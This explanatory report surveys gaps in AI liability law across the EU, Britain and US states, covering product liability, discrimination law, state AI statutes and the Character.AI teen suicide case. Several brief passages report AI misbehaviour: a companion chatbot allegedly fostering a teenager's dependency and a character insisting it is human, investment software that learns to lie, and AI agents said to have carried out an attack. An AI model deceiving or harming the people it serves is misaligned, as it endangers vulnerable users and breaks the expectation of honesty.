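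As in England, the patient could still lose if the service misses fewer tumours than radiologists do. Nor is the service defective just because a better one exists. But the court has to consider the product's ability to keep learning, and the manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own software updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

Developers also keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product. Finland has long disallowed this defence and will continue to do so, while Hungary limits it for medicines.

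The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, so the user of the wellbeing app may have a claim if he becomes ill. It also covers the loss of personal data, such as family photographs, and damage to property, unless the claimant uses the property only for work. The €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. Injured people normally have ten years from the product's release to claim, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

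### The losses it leaves out

The preamble also says that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. According to the French publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses their money. Clyde & Co give the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI underestimates Christmas demand. The retailer would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, as it would in England.

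So the directive does not help the nurse, the locked-out courier or most of the people in AWO's cases, who lost money, work or opportunities.

Even for injuries, the old rules will matter for years. The new directive applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so a diagnostic program that a hospital bought in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. The new directive originally applied to products sold after 9 December, while the old one covered only those sold before that date, so a product first sold on 9 December fell under neither. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

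Most member states seem unlikely to be ready. Reed Smith counted only three that had finished their national laws by August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Wolf Theiss reports that Slovakia has since finished its law too. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), says it passed the bill.

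Others were far behind in late November. Neither Poland's nor Bulgaria's draft had reached parliament. Austria had finished consulting the public only on 12 November and had not submitted a government bill. The Czech parliament had a bill but had not passed it, and Romania had only a draft ordinance. In August, Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, though some of them may have acted since.

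These delays create a temporary gap that a survey of EU legislation would not show. A patient generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her own country has put it into national law. She can ask a judge to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for being late, which is much harder than suing the company. Bulgaria's draft would deal with the problem by applying retroactively to products sold after 8 December.

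### The liability law that the Commission dropped

The Commission proposed the new product rules and an AI Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022. The directive was proposed for claims that depend on somebody's fault, which can include claims for financial loss and discrimination, depending on the country.

The European Commission's impact assessment relied heavily on businesses' worries. In a 2020 survey, companies ranked liability among the top three obstacles to using AI. Of those that planned to adopt AI but hadn't yet done so, 43 per cent named it as the most relevant external obstacle. Officials estimated that clearer rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. In a consultation that drew 233 responses, consumer groups, academics and individual citizens overwhelmingly wanted action on the burden of proof, but larger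 companies were more cautious. The evidence that firms were nervous about legal uncertainty is fairly good. The evidence about victims is weaker because few AI cases had reached the courts.

In a study for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, law professor Raphaële Xenidis describes how the proposal would have worked (Xenidis (2025), *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*). A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and would have presumed a breach of the duty of care if they refused. If a company had broken a duty, for example by failing to manage risks as the AI Act required, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output.

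To get that second presumption, the claimant had to show that the breach occurred, that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. Xenidis thought that individual victims of discrimination would have struggled to show this. The proposal would have given the nurse a way to see the lender's records, which matters a great deal in her case. But it created no new rights to compensation, so national law would still have decided whether anyone owed her the roughly €900 she lost.

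The Commission had considered going further, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for some dangerous AI systems, but left that to a later review. A study that the European Parliament's research service published in September 2024 criticised the Commission for not examining strict liability thoroughly enough, and proposed a wider law on software.

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the governments. It was also trying to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. The same week, US vice-president JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but the Commission denied giving in to American pressure. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through Parliament, objected to the withdrawal.

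There was a reasonable case for dropping the proposed AI Liability Directive. It relied on duties in the AI Act that had not yet begun to apply, and the new product directive already covered the most serious physical injuries. It would have added another layer to national rules that judges understood, and companies would have had to learn its presumptions before anybody knew whether the existing rules were failing. But two of these arguments are now weaker, because the high-risk duties will start in 2027 and the product directive never covered the financial losses and discrimination that the proposal might have reached.

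Members of the European Parliament took up AI liability again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation.

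Neither argument fully addresses the gap. The product directive already covers the charger, and from 9 December it should also cover software that injures people. Kokalari's rulebook mostly does not provide compensation, and its high-risk rules are not yet in force. Van Sparrentak had a stronger argument when she asked for a law that also covers testing and development. The product directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service, so it may not cover harm from a model still in the laboratory. In an interview that month, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

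For now, claims based on contract or fault remain a matter for each country, as the preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) confirms, and national rules differ widely. In France, anyone whose fault causes damage has to repair it, and courts apply this rule to purely financial loss. A nurse in Lyon could therefore claim her extra interest if she could prove that the lender had been at fault. Germany's main negligence rule covers harm to such things as health and property, but not purely financial loss, so a nurse in Cologne would have to qualify for an exception, perhaps by showing that the lender broke a statute meant to protect people like her.

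French courts compensate patients for losing a chance of a cure, but the House of Lords refused to do so in 2005. A French patient whose doctor carelessly relied on a bad scan report might be compensated for part of her loss, even if she would probably have died anyway.

### Discrimination law and its missing categories

EU equality law helps claimants with proof more than ordinary negligence law does. A claimant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can make the employer or company prove that there was none. But claimants need those facts first, and the rules don't protect everyone in every situation.

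Xenidis found that the EU's equality directives have gaps in their scope. They prohibit discrimination by race or sex when people buy goods and services, but not discrimination by age, disability, sexual orientation or religion. If a lender's model gives disabled applicants lower scores, the directives don't forbid it, although many national laws do. This gap also predates AI. The Commission proposed to fill it in 2008, but a law of this kind needs every government's agreement, and the proposal stalled.

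Her examples of public bodies suggest that detection is an even bigger problem. Researchers found that a prototype built for Austria's employment agency, which predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work, disadvantaged single mothers and people from migrant backgrounds. French campaigners asked for details of a system that scores families on benefits for the risk of fraud or error. They received the code of older models but not of the one in use, and a partly redacted list of variables. In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped to label parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and they could not find out why or challenge it. Xenidis notes that Finnish public bodies, by contrast, must publish information about their automated systems and tell people when a decision involves one.

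She wrote the study with equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal, which would gain a bigger role if lawmakers accepted her argument. The study concentrates on public administration, so it covers private lenders and employers less. Regardless of her opinion of equality bodies, the French and Dutch cases show that people may be unable to use a strong right against discrimination because they can't see how the system treated them.

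The AI Act may help with this. Authorities that receive a report of a serious incident involving discrimination by a high-risk system must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Separate directives, which member states had to put into law by June 2026, call for equality bodies to have the staff and technology to examine automated systems. It is unclear whether governments will pay for that staff and technology, and Britain's EHRC is a discouraging precedent.

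For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop, use and study AI in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Many knew about data protection and bias but had little idea how to assess risks to other rights, such as the right to an effective remedy. Some relied on human oversight to catch mistakes, which the agency thought was not enough by itself. Interviews can't measure how common these problems are, but the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate their lack of knowledge.

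The agency also worried about an exemption in the AI Act. A system on the high-risk list may be exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether the exemption applies. A company could argue that software which puts job applications in order for a recruiter only prepares the recruiter's decision. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which should bring most recruitment tools under the rules, but it could still create the kind of threshold gap the Act was meant to close.

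### Old consumer rules and the Digital Fairness Act

In October 2024 the Commission published its fitness check of three consumer directives, which cover unfair commercial practices, consumer rights and unfair contract terms. It estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, while businesses spent at most €737 million a year complying with the directives. An earlier study for the Commission found that 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps used at least one "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make.

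Officials concluded that the laws were still fit for purpose in principle but were becoming less effective against dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). They blamed weaknesses including insufficient enforcement, legal uncertainty and the risk that national rules will diverge (the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*). Courts had also decided too few cases to settle who counts as a "vulnerable consumer" (McCann FitzGerald's *Digital Fairness Act*). This gap matters for companion apps because their loneliest users may be the easiest to exploit.

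In response, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add nearly twenty specific duties. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would not need the kind of national laws that are delaying the product liability rules. The proposal covers addictive features, personalised prices and AI agents that act for consumers. A companion proposal would allow fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for cross-border abuses (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026)).

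According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, the impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time. That is more than the minimum total loss estimated two years earlier. The two figures probably don't count the same things, and the mismatch is a reason to be careful with both. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it still leaves too much of the work to users. On the day the proposal appeared, four academics left open whether it would protect people well from AI agents and personalised prices (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

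Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and they took more than three years to adopt the AI Act. Some of the proposed bans would cover conduct that is already illegal. For example, a shop that falsely claims it has only two coats left misleads its customers under the 2005 directive, but a consumer authority may have to show that the claim was likely to affect what an average customer bought. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that enforcement is the real reason for the change. Under a specific ban, the authority would not have to show that effect, though it would still need staff to check whether there were only two coats.

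## What US states found missing and the laws they passed

US state legislatures pass AI laws without anything like the European Commission's impact assessments. Evidence of what the states think is missing from existing law comes from the attorneys general who enforce their laws, a few official study groups and the new statutes themselves.

### What attorneys general told companies

A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and can usually sue companies that cheat or discriminate against residents. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell was the first to publish guidance on AI, in April 2024, according to Pierce Atwood's *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence*. Oregon's attorney general followed that December, and California's and New Jersey's in January 2025. All four told companies that existing laws apply to AI, but they cited different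 laws and gave different examples of harm.

| State | Main laws | Examples of unlawful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Consumer protection, discrimination, data security | Claiming without testing that a system is free from bias |
| Oregon | Trade practices, privacy, data security, equality | Fake reviews, "flash sales" that never end, extreme prices set by software in an emergency |
| California | Unfair competition, civil rights, privacy, health care | Insurance software that overrides doctors' views on necessary treatment |
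| New Jersey | Discrimination | Productivity software that penalises breaks to express breast milk |

Massachusetts Attorney General Campbell's office relied mainly on Chapter 93A, a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* points out that AI companies promise accurate and fair systems while also calling them black boxes that nobody fully understands. It concludes that "claimed inscrutability" does not exempt companies from the law. It also lists selling or using an AI system that is not robust enough for real-world conditions as an unfair practice.

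That could help a nurse in Boston whose lender's model misreads her night-shift pay. A judge might object that the rule concerns warranties and the lender never sold her the model. But if she won, Chapter 93A would generally make the lender pay her legal fees, and the court could double or triple her damages if the breach was deliberate. The nurse in England would have to bring her £900 claim without the prospect of recovering legal fees or multiplied damages.

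Oregon's advice covered more everyday conduct. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Guidance from Attorney General Ellen Rosenblum* (2024) loosely describes AI as new products that pass the Turing test, meaning they behave indistinguishably from a person. Credit-scoring models don't fit that description, although the guidance applies equality law to a mortgage approval system. It also explains that Oregonians can opt out of AI profiling in decisions about matters such as housing and lending. A company needs people's consent to train a model on data it collected for another purpose, and rewriting its privacy notice is not enough.

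New Jersey dealt only with discrimination, but in more depth. An employer can violate the state's Law Against Discrimination without intending to, even if another company built the software or the employer doesn't understand how it works (New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025)). If a tool disproportionately harms a protected group, the employer has to show that the tool serves a substantial and legitimate interest and that no alternative would serve that interest with less discrimination. Whether the employer tested the tool for bias counts as evidence.

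The guidance came out less than two weeks before President Trump returned to office, and it cites advice that the federal employment commission has since taken down. New Jersey's rule does not depend on that advice, so a lender whose model marks down applicants for career breaks could still face state action, even after federal agencies stopped prioritizing such cases. State attorneys general can also enforce some federal consumer laws. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) predicted that they would step in as the new administration rolled back federal AI policy.

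All this is the opinion of the officials who would bring the cases. McDermott Will & Emery's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* describes California's advice as a sign that its attorney general was willing to "push the limits" of existing law, and courts may not follow him. The advisories also share a weakness with British regulators' strategy statements, because they list the laws that apply but don't identify harms that those laws fail to reach.

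Several attorneys general have acted on this view. In July 2025 Campbell's office reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest's lending model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that Earnest did not give some rejected applicants accurate reasons. The facts are similar to the nurse's, and Massachusetts did not need an AI statute to pursue them.

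Ken Paxton of Texas had used ordinary consumer law in September 2024 against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. He alleged that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy by advertising fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a penalty. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, mainly under its consumer law. In November California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents.

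The two settlements show that states can use old laws to make a company change its behaviour. No judge ruled on either case, so the settlements don't establish that the states were right about the law. Both concerned conduct that an investigator could describe in familiar terms, such as a false advertisement or an unfair refusal.

### What the study groups looked for

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who runs Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025 and issued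 the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy that June, after taking comments.

The group reviewed research on AI and compared it with earlier cases, such as tobacco, where companies knew about dangers that the public did not. It found that outsiders knew too little about how developers tested their models, and that researchers who examined a model without permission risked losing their accounts or being sued. There was no general system for collecting reports of AI incidents. Whistleblower laws mostly protected employees who reported illegal conduct, but a developer could do something very dangerous without breaking any law.

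Newsom had just rejected a stronger bill, and Li had founded an AI company, so the group was unlikely to recommend strict controls. It also declined to support or oppose any particular bill. Its finding on whistleblowers is still fairly strong evidence of a rule gap, because readers can easily check the reasoning against the statutes. The group didn't work through the law scenario by scenario, as AWO did in Britain, and it wrote little about whether injured people could get compensation.

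In 2024 Washington state's legislature set up a 19-member task force, run by the attorney general's office, that included legislators and people from industry, labour and civil liberties groups. The task force's interim report in December 2025 recommended that developers disclose more about their training data, that police disclose which AI tools they use, and that qualified clinicians make any decision to refuse insurance approval for treatment. The recommendations cover gaps that members could agree on, so harms on which industry and unions disagreed were less likely to be included.

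In February 2025, Colorado's task force sorted the proposed changes to the state's 2024 AI law by how much its members agreed on them. They could settle some definitions, but they firmly disagreed about the central duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and about which small companies to exempt. After months of meetings, they could not agree on whether the law filled a gap.

### "The AI did it"

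Utah passed one of the first general AI laws in the country, SB 149, in March 2024. A company accused of violating the consumer laws that the state's consumer protection division enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the misleading statement or committed the unlawful act. Under the law, a person can also be guilty of a crime if they commit it with the help of generative AI or intentionally prompt the AI to commit it.

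California extended the idea to compensation claims with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the claimant was partly to blame.

Both laws respond to a question English lawyers have asked, which is whether a system's own behaviour could break the chain of causation. California's AB 316 stops a developer from making that argument directly, but it allows the developer to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable, which might achieve nearly the same result. Utah's criminal provision doesn't cover a system that does something nobody asked for, such as the investment software in the Law Commission's example, which learns to lie.

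There was little sign that courts in either state were accepting the defence when legislators banned it. The laws probably closed no existing gap, though they may have prevented one from opening later. They may still save claimants time, because companies can no longer raise the defence.

### Developers that nobody supervised

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows his experts' report fairly closely. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office,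 or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

No earlier California law imposed these reporting duties, so SB 53 is better evidence of a rule gap than most state AI laws. More than a year later, Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed some of the same gaps, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 does only part of what the committee wanted, because it gives no official the power to halt a release. Its strongest whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, and other employees who notice something alarming have less protection. The computing threshold could also create a threshold gap if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, though the state's technology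 department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

New York legislators passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final law sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and creates an office to oversee developers. The commercial site AI Law Tracker lists 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date.

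Governors in both states rejected or weakened a stronger bill before signing one that mostly requires disclosure. The enacted laws may therefore be an incomplete record of the gaps legislators saw. SB 53, for example, leaves out precautions that California's legislators had already voted for in SB 1047.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, but not ordinary customer service bots. A company that runs one must have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for them.

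Under the law, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The user of the wellbeing app in AWO's scenarios would have a clearer claim in California if the app counted as a companion and the company had no protocol, but he might not if the company followed a protocol that didn't work.

Consumer law already banned deceiving users, and Kentucky relies on that ban in its case against Character.AI. Bereaved parents had also filed lawsuits before SB 243 existed. SB 243 adds a duty that applies before anybody is hurt and a fixed minimum payment for people whose losses are hard to value. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, saying it might lead to a total ban on children using them. Colorado has since passed its own chatbot law, HB 26-1263, and its attorney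 general is writing the rules.

### Texas, Colorado and discrimination

Texas's AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits people from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. An early draft would have imposed broad duties on companies that use AI in important decisions, as Colorado's 2024 law did, but legislators abandoned that approach.

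Most of what the Texas law bans for private companies was probably illegal already. Under the law, a disproportionate effect on one group is not enough by itself to prove intent. An employer whose software rejects mothers returning from leave, without anyone intending it, could therefore break New Jersey's decades-old discrimination law while complying with Texas's new AI law, though it would still be subject to ordinary employment law.

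Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, went furthest. It required developers and deployers of AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required deployers to assess the effects of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, partly because it regulated results regardless of intent. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit continued. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had said he would not enforce the law that summer.

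Legislators then replaced it within two weeks. The senate passed the new bill by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies mainly on notices and a right to human review.

Suppose the nurse with the leaking roof lives in Denver. The lender must tell her in advance that it uses software to help decide. If it refuses her, it has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language and explain how she can find out the system's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026)). She can correct inaccurate data, but that wouldn't help her, because the lender's data were accurate and the right to correction doesn't cover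 predictions or scores.

Her best hope is the human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available evidence and must not default to the software's output. Unlike the British safeguards for automated decisions, the law applies even if a clerk approves each refusal, as long as the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. But the lender has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and lawyers will probably argue about what that means for an $8,000 loan.

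California's new privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day but have a different scope. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgement, so a company can avoid them by giving a qualified person real influence over the decision. They also leave out many smaller businesses, which Colorado includes. But California requires a company to offer either a way to opt out of the software or an appeal to a person, with some exceptions.

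The Colorado law creates no new right to sue. If the lender breaks its notice duties, only the attorney general can act, and until 2030 he must first offer 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that 0.4 of a full-time post would be enough to oversee every employer, landlord, lender and school in the state that uses such software. In a letter about the draft rules, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

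Colorado's law does more for people with discrimination claims under existing law. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable, and requires courts to divide liability according to fault. It also cancels contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) thinks companies should review their supplier contracts immediately as a result. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights has complained about British developers using such terms to pass liability down the supply chain. But most of the duties in Colorado's law don't apply to hospitals covered by federal health privacy law, except as employers, or to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

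PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new law moves attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is generous, since Colorado dropped the duty that dealt most directly with outcomes. The new duties mostly help people discover that software was involved, so they address part of the redress gap. Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases he brought and how many companies failed to correct a violation. The requirement expires in 2030, so there may be only two reports.

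### Whether a new law proves a gap

Business groups and technology investors often argue that states should enforce the laws they have. They say fraud is illegal whether a person or an AI writes the email, and that separate AI rules in each state mainly add costs that small companies can't afford. The advisories from state attorneys general support much of this argument. If New Jersey is right that its discrimination law covers software from any supplier, it's hard to see why the state would need a separate ban on discrimination by AI.

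Industry's complaints about Colorado are more practical. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before having to comply, and that nobody had estimated the cost of compliance. He asked for at least twelve months from publication, a grace period or a staged start. He added that a promise to pursue only egregious violations doesn't bind the attorney general later. Both people who want strong enforcement and companies that want certainty have reason to dislike that promise.

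States reply that existing laws apply mostly after harm has occurred and that Congress has not acted. Forty attorneys general from both parties made a similar case to Congress in May 2025, when they opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The states' argument is strongest for SB 53, because ordinary consumer law gives nobody a reason to report a near miss. It is weaker for discrimination, because the same officials say their existing powers there are good. The industry's position also has a weakness, because AI companies facing lawsuits over chatbots have argued that some existing laws don't apply to them.

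Legislators also pass AI laws for reasons other than filling gaps. Voters worry about AI, and a bill with "artificial intelligence" in the title is more visible than money for an understaffed enforcement office. A better test of whether a new statute fills a gap is whether it allows a claim or requires an action that the old law did not. SB 53, SB 243 and Colorado's notice and review duties pass that test. Texas's bans mostly fail it, and AB 316 is hard to judge until a defendant tries the argument it forbids.

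### The federal attempt to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year freeze on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws that November. That attempt also failed.

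President Trump tried other methods in an executive order of December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and federal agencies to consider withholding some funding from states whose laws the administration thought too burdensome. It criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. The president cannot repeal state laws, so the order depends on courts striking them down, Congress overriding them or states backing down to avoid losing money. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

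The most detailed attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)). The 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

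By September, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that the process might not be quick. In late November, companies were still preparing for the Colorado and California rules to start on 1 January.

If Congress passed something like the June draft, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the state laws most clearly overridden, because both regulate how companies develop powerful models. Unless the federal law replaced their provisions, developers would no longer have to report incidents to those states, and some of their employees would lose whistleblower protection. The draft's outside audits, which neither state requires, would partly make up for this.

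The override might weaken Colorado's notices indirectly. The lender has to give the nurse in Denver details about its system only as far as it receives them from the developer, and the developer's duty to supply them could count as a law on AI development. If the override suspended that duty, the lender could comply with the remaining law and still tell her very little. A court would probably have to decide whether SB 243's suicide protocols regulate how a company develops a chatbot or how it runs one.

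The ten-year freeze that the Senate rejected would have reached much further, covering most laws that single out AI, whether they apply to developers or to the companies that use their systems. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Massachusetts could still have sued Earnest under laws that apply to every lender, but the nurse in Denver would have lost her right to ask for a human review.

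## What courts have decided when AI systems caused harm

If existing law covers AI harm, some injured people should have won cases under it by now. Since 2023, American claimants have brought dozens of cases against AI companies, and British and European claimants a handful, so we can check some of the predictions that attorneys general and expert panels have made.

### A teenager and his chatbot

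Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and he talked mostly to ones from *Game of Thrones*. Within months he had left his school basketball team and fallen in love with one of the characters. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he killed himself, moments after exchanging messages with the character. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. Google had supplied computing power and later rehired the founders.

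This account comes from Garcia's complaint, and no court has tested it. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage an American judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Conway dismissed a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress and let the others go ahead, including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

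Florida law doesn't usually hold anyone liable for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital might. Garcia accepted that the company never had physical custody of her son. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Conway instead relied on a 1992 ruling to find a duty of care. That ruling, about a man whose trenching machine hit a buried power cable, requires anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it to take precautions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English judges to extend old cases to AI in much the same way.

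The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the power of both courts and legislatures to penalise speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games, which the Supreme Court protects as speech, but had not explained why words that a model strings together are expressive.

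Free-speech lawyers criticized the ruling that let the Character AI lawsuit proceed. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman wrote that strings of words are obviously speech and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. The free-speech group FIRE argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train a model. Goldman is probably right that the words count as speech, but that would not have ended the case, because American courts award damages for some kinds of speech, including fraud and defamation.

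Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, and that it had knowingly helped distribute a defective product. She wrote that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology that Google made public, and she relied on allegations that the two companies had cooperated much more closely. Goldman also feared that any company supplying a model for someone else's app could become strictly liable for the app, but the ruling is narrower than that.

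The judge refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas also settled, on terms that were not available, according to ABC 17 News. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the dispute (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death.

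### Whether software is a product

Most American states hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but judges have usually refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom hunters who had needed liver transplants after relying on a field guide. The court decided that the words in the book weren't a product, but added that software might be. In 2020 another appeals court decided that a risk-scoring program wasn't a product either, rejecting that argument from a mother who blamed the program for her son's murder. New Jersey had used it before releasing the suspect from jail.

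Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, including the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike stammering, but not for complaints about the ideas the characters expressed. She drew on a Florida case in which a trial judge had treated the Lyft app as a product after a pedestrian blamed it for distracting the driver who hit her.

Goldman thinks this distinction fails, because nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it does. For example, the company designed its characters to seem human, but a character's insistence that it is a real person reaches the user as words. He also argued that the Constitution bars governments from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. That argument has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography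 sites to check visitors' ages.

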